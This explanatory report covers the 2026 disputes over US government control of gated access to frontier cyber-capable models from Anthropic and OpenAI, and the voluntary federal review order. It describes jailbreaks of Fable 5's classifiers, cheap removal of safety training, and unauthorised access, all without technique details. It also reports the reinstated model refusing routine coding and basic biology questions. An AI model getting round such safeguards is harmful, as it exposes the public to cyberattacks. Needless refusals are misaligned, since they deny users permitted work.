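# Government control of access to frontier AI models: the arguments and the 2026 cases

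## What is a gated release, and how can a government control one?

A gated release is a release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which only selected users get the model, or its strongest capabilities, for a time or indefinitely. In the first half of 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, gated their most capable computer security tools, and the United States government began to influence who was selected and when everyone else could get access. The practice is called developer gating when the company chooses the users and runs the programme itself, and government gating when a government requests, approves or orders the restriction. In practice, the developer has the accounts, the identity checks and the servers, so a government that wants to keep a model from someone has to get the developer to do it.

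### Why a developer can withdraw access but cannot recall weights

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models and sell remote access. Customers type into an app or connect a program through an application programming interface (API), and get answers back without receiving the weights. Developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download.

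Developers also try to stop their models from giving dangerous help, such as code for attacking a stranger's network. Their safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, often a cleverly worded request.

Much of the thinking about gated access goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which starts from the observation that a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that does useful work. A developer can hand over the file, or it can keep the file and let people use the model within limits. Once the developer hands over the file, it cannot take it back, and the recipients can give it to others.

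A developer also can't solve the problem by publishing only part of the information. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Without that code, users couldn't use the chatbot at all, but a substitute found online gave them full use of it.

After release, a company that hosts its model can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Safeguards built into the weights can also be removed cheaply. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety test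 of the published model is therefore weak evidence that altered copies are safe.

A government needs the cooperation of only one company to suspend a hosted model, but to recall published weights it would have to reach everyone who had kept a copy, and nobody has a list of those people.

### From closed to open

Between a secret model and a freely downloadable one there are several stopping places. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels:

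1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over a period.
3. Hosted: users work with the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
4. Cloud or API access: outside programs can connect to the model, and the developer can track what they do.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights.
6. Fully open: users get the weights and everything else, including the training data.

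A developer can gate either a hosted model or a download by limiting access to a chosen group instead of opening it to the public. Solaiman thought gated downloads were unreliable, though, because researchers share files within their circles.

Developers used staged releases before the present dispute. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. A staged release gives a developer this time only while the model's weights stay private. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022, first offering a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

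Solaiman also pointed out that whoever controls access to a gated model makes decisions that concentrate power, a concern that recurs throughout the later debate. Shevlane addressed the same concern in a passing remark about institutional design in 2022, saying that companies need not make these decisions alone, since other bodies could take them over or governments could regulate them.

### Four degrees of government control

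A government that wants a say over a gate can apply different amounts of legal force. In rising order:

- An informal request: officials tell a company what they want without any legal order, as when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to its Mythos model, a dispute that Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* describes.
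- A voluntary review: developers agree to let the government test a model before release, the approach of the executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026.
- An order or licence requirement aimed at one company: the government forbids a named developer to supply a model to certain people without permission, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026.
- A statute for all: a legislature sets the same duties for every developer whose models cross a threshold.

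Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes both June measures and gives the length of the review as up to 30 days. The nearest existing template for a statute is the European Union's AI Act. Toh and Jain explain that, under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties. Those duties concern the developer's conduct but, unlike gating, don't determine which customers may use the model.

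The ranking is by legal force, which may not match practical effect. A company that wants government contracts, or fears an order, may treat a request as binding. Outsiders also have much less to examine or challenge in a request than in a statute, because a request may have no published text.

### US policy before April 2026

For more than a year before the first of these interventions, federal policy had moved in the opposite direction. Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set reporting thresholds for very large models, and signed an order against policies that hold back American AI innovation. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).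 He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*).

The new administration had also inherited a rule that would have put some frontier models under export control. The Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and, for the first time according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, model weights. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set out in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It did not cover open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. An export licence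 would do little to restrict a file that anyone abroad can already download.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its main reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it.

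Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law firm's review from mid-2026, found that the department was declining to enforce the rule but had still not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations, though many accounts treat it as gone. So the only federal control written for the weights of frontier models remained in the regulations throughout this period but had never operated in practice.

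### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave computer security as its reason in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers had worried most about the model's ability to go beyond finding flaws and turn them into complete attacks.

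Anthropic's reason for a gated release, rather than keeping the model to itself, is that defenders can start repairing the most important systems before similar models become widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated tools for finding bugs did. But they think attackers could gain more in the short term if developers release the models carelessly. This is a developer's account of its own product, and outsiders could check only part of it because Anthropic was withholding details of the many flaws that nobody had yet patched.

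Anthropic admitted its trusted partners, the organisations that may use a gated model before the public, through Project Glasswing. Counts of the first group range from 40 to 50 because the lower figure leaves out the partners Anthropic identified by name. In its April announcement, Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentioned "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software. Together, these come to a little over 50, which fits the "roughly 50 initial partners" in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

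Glasswing partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay, so Glasswing was also a commercial product with a restricted customer list. Security Boulevard reports that unauthorised users gained access to the model through private channels shortly after the limited release.

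On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare, provided each met its security requirements. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities eventually. It said general release would require much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

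One week later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public. Stimson Center describes it as the same underlying model with several layers of safeguards on top. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This seems inconsistent with the statement of 2 June, but Anthropic may have chosen a stronger, less precise filter because blocking whole subjects is easier than distinguishing a defender's question from an attacker's. Either way, the restriction on the public had narrowed from the whole model in April to its most dangerous uses in June.

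### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI had started earlier, in February 2026, with a looser scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the safeguards for people and organisations who can show that they work in computer defence. It built a wider programme, Daybreak, on that scheme, which Turner (2026), *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, dates to 12 May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three tiers. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's main model, with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, under closer checks, got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI had said of Trusted Access for Cyber that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads as a criticism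 of Anthropic's hand-picked list, although OpenAI's scheme predates that list.

Anthropic at first withheld a model, whereas OpenAI mostly withheld permission to make requests that its public model refuses. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the company trained the special version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public one. This matters for any government that wants to rely on the gate, because if the public model already has most of the ability, its safeguards are the real barrier. A successful jailbreak would then give an outsider much of what the vetting was supposed to reserve for defenders.

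In August OpenAI reorganised the upper tiers as Daybreak Blue, for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for specialised testing. It also let approved security firms use the models on behalf of clients. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), those clients receive the service but not access to the models. Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. On 6 October it opened a three-tier verification programme to which security teams can apply, and said that members of Project Glasswing would move into the Specialized Access tier.

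## What did the US government do in 2026?

The government first intervened in April 2026, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations had access that month, and Anthropic had proposed adding roughly 70 more. The Wall Street Journal reported the White House's opposition on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and an unnamed administration official gave Bloomberg the same account, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

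### The April objection to more Mythos users

Officials gave Anthropic two reasons, misuse and computing capacity, Security Boulevard reports. Outsiders had already got into the restricted model once, and at the end of March Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which raised doubts about how well the company could protect sensitive material. Government staff were also already using Mythos for security work, and officials worried that more users would make the service worse for those staff. Anthropic had signed deals for more computing power, but not all of it was in place.

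The concerns about misuse and capacity support different policies. If the danger is misuse, each new user adds to it, however many servers Anthropic has. The capacity concern is that of a customer who doesn't want to share limited servers, and more servers would resolve it. The White House was acting as both a regulator and a customer. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes the White House as moving slowly towards bringing Anthropic back into government use at the time, after months of conflict between the company and the Pentagon.

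Anthropic declined to comment on the first reports, and the informal objection did not stop the expansion for long. For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people involved. They report that in the following weeks Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. So officials were already approving partners by name before the much larger dispute in June.

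Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. (The total is close to the roughly 150 new partners that Anthropic announced on 2 June, and may reflect the same expansion.) One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. The longer list still damaged trust, according to the Post, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release came out.

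### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, at the same time.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and met no objection. In a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. If these accounts from Anthropic's side are right, the government changed its mind within three days.

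The change began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another purpose, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

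Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had to respond on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic did not comply by the deadline. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

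The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because the law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. There is a separate dispute over whether export law covers the remote use of a model at all, and one customer, Legion LegalTech, has sued over it.

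Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of diversion, meaning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models. Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Lutnick had named a category of risk without giving the evidence for it, so Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was probably behind the order.

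The letter left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) called the order the most significant US intervention to date in an AI company's operations.

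### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's side in a public post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. By his account, officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government. Sacks presented this as his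 belief after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but denied that it led to anything dangerous. On 12 June it wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June it had reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws in its tests. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones of its own, could produce the same demonstration.

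Part of the disagreement comes from how Fable 5's safeguards work. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering certain requests. It set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone can therefore get past the classifiers but only get answers to requests within that margin, which are far from help with a real attack. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within the margin, and contrasted it with a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by 30 June.

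Sacks cared more that the filter could be bypassed than about what this bypass had produced. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He had a point, because Fable 5 has the full abilities of Mythos behind its filter, which makes a small gap more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model. But Anthropic had the stronger argument about this particular gap, because it could name other models that did the same things.

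That comparison shows that the government had singled out one product for an ability that many products share, but not that the ability is harmless. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" at a demonstration. Jassy had similarly told Bessent that all the frontier models concerned him.

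Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. However, Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting the company's position. The Commerce Department had forced the product off the market, but according to Anthropic, the department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined both the original safeguards and their replacement and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

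The government may have acted mainly for reasons other than the severity of the jailbreak. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Such a suspicion would explain Lutnick's wording about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does.

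In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress yet another account of the decision. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

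### What changed before the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days. On 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross attended. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. They cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known technique can produce such guardrails, and Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable 5.

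The government first eased its controls on Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, which suggests that officials found it easier to trust a list of named organisations than to rely on the model's safeguards.

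Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Axios added that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and within days some users complained about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

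The company also made promises about future models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats these security commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. Anthropic undertook to:

- give designated government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
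- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- help develop a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, but a scale for rating jailbreaks was newer. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are sound, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The industry had no agreed scale in June, so the two sides had been arguing without a shared definition of seriousness.

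The new classifier closed one known gap but did not make Fable 5 jailbreak-proof. Anthropic still thought making any model jailbreak-proof was probably impossible. So if officials had demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, they accepted much less than they had asked for.

The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after it withdrew the legal requirement. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored access for some US organisations after the 26 June approval, and was still coordinating with the government on its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. This may be why S&P Global describes the restriction as partially reversed, while Anthropic describes the controls as lifted. The public went without Fable 5 for about 18 days, and foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

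### The GPT-5.6 preview

During the June dispute, an unnamed administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, but that any model that did would need to go through the administration. Companies had no published rule setting out this requirement. Within two weeks, the government applied it to OpenAI.

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The offices made the request for security reasons while the administration was still building a framework for testing new models. A source told Axios that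 the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic shutdown.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session on 24 June that OpenAI would start with a limited preview because the government had asked it to, and that this was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and said OpenAI had made clear to the government that it would prefer a different arrangement in the long term.

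The preview opened on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It was much smaller than the Mythos annex, with 20 partners according to Quartz (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

OpenAI's public wording was milder than Altman's memo. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that the government had to approve them. The memo is probably the better guide, since Altman was explaining to his own employees how the process would work. OpenAI did say clearly in the announcement that it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

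In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release. Tests cannot capture every way that people might use the model or combine it with other tools, so the company wanted to proceed in stages. That passage alone leaves some doubt about whose idea the preview was, but Altman removed most of that doubt in a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. He began with "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had replaced its planned open launch with the limited preview at the government's request.

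OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing only about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. The preview also held back the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, so the restriction was broader than a concern about the strongest model would require. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, though all three new models had improved on a second cyber test.

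CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had predicted.

On launch day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that he did not say what the changes were. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. Anthropic, by contrast, had described its new classifier and given a figure for it. Without similar details from OpenAI, outsiders cannot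 judge how much the 13 days added to the safety of GPT-5.6.

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post from a week earlier in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic was under a licence requirement, so Lutnick had something to approve, whereas OpenAI had received a request. Yet OpenAI also said that it had received a green light from US government leadership, Smillie reports, and it waited until then to release the models.

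### The Gold Eagle report

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House would decide which organisations could get access to the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public. Until then, the developers had drawn up the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, and the government had intervened case by case. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that future lists would need government approval. The job would go to Gold Eagle, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House had launched that week.

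Three other outlets repeated CNBC's report with different degrees of certainty, but added no independent confirmation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presents the change as fact. Quartz (2026) attributes to CNBC the claim that the programme would create a central body with authority over partners. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* says only that future rollouts "could" require approval.

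The White House denied CNBC's report. An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This doesn't fully address the claim, because CNBC's sources had described government approval of early users, not of releases. Officials had already approved 111 organisations for Mythos Preview, more than 100 for Mythos 5 and the preview customers for GPT-5.6. A permanent office for making these decisions would have been new, but the evidence for it is the word of two anonymous sources against an official denial.

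### The autumn releases

By August the administration had a draft framework for its reviews. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish it, and companies not invited to the staff-level meetings of 4 August did not know what it contained. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner. Outsiders cannot compare a company's rollout with the framework, so the origin of later restrictions is harder to establish.

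Two frontier models have since started with limited access. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access. At least part of OpenAI's restriction looks like developer gating, because the company had placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its internal risk policy and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. It is unclear whether officials also asked for the staggered start of either model, since a company would begin with a short list of users whether it was following its own policy or a government request.

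### The interventions compared

| Episode | Instrument | Stated reason | Company's response | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview expansion, April | Informal objection | Misuse; computing capacity for government users | Declined to comment at first; later gave officials a partner list | Some weeks | Administration approved 111 organisations |
| Fable 5, June | "Is informed" letter requiring a licence for foreign persons | Diversion to foreign military intelligence; officials also cited a jailbreak | Shut the model down for everyone; disputed the severity; added a classifier | 12 to 30 June; public access from 1 July | Commerce withdrew the requirement |
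| Mythos 5, June | Same letter | Same | Shut the model down for all partners | Two weeks for approved US partners, longer for others | More than 100 US institutions regained permission on 26 June; Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Request from two White House offices | "Mythos-like" capability while the testing framework was unfinished | Complied, but opposed the process as a long-term default | 26 June to 9 July | Public release after CAISI testing and unspecified changes |
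| Gold Eagle, July | Reported plan for central approval of partner lists | Not stated; White House disputes the report | None reported | Not applicable | Unconfirmed |

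## How does the federal review work, and is it voluntary?

The federal review is legally voluntary. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order cites no statute that gives the government authority over model releases, and a president can't create that authority by executive order alone. A developer may therefore lawfully decline to take part, but there is dispute about what would happen to one that declined.

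### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a review, in consultation with White House and Commerce Department officials. It works as follows:

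1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a way of measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks.
2. They set a threshold on that benchmark. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
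5. The developer may work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only computer security, so the order's definition would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology.

A developer can decline to ask for a decision, share its model or consult on partners, but it can't opt out of being designated. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that nothing in the order makes the NSA's decision depend on a developer's request. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that participating developers have limited ability to challenge a designation. A developer can't see the threshold, officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

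Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Tillipman thinks developers would game the benchmark almost immediately if officials published its prompts or scoring. But the government could publish the threshold and still keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export control has worked this way for decades: the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered its rules, but classified its methods of assessment.

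AI makes this harder because developers find out how good a model is at hacking only after training it, whereas engineers know the length of an encryption key before building the product. A public threshold would have to describe capabilities in words or use a proxy such as computing power. De Mooy considers computing power a useful screen but a poor definition of risk.

The order also created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Its listed tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. CNBC's sources claimed in July that Gold Eagle also approves a model's early users. The order's description of the clearinghouse does not include that task, so any such role comes from somewhere else.

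### Why the public may wait longer than 30 days

An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for a signing in May but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he worried about American companies losing their lead as China competed with them.

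Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the draft and signed orders. The signed order allows 30 days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Tillipman reports that the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing was in the draft and remains in the signed order.

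The public may wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get it. As Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains, under the order a limited release to partners would follow the government's access period, and the order sets no limit on how long that release may last. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 took 13 days. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a preview of the same length, the public would get the model after 43 days.

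De Mooy adds that the order does not define when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. The text does favour the developer in one respect: the period runs up to the developer's planned release date, and nothing in the order lets the government postpone that date. Read literally, the order describes a notice period, and officials would need some other means to make release depend on their permission.

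### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials had also told AI firms they would host a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. But the text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

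Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios reported in September that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document. Their accounts therefore rely partly on memory.

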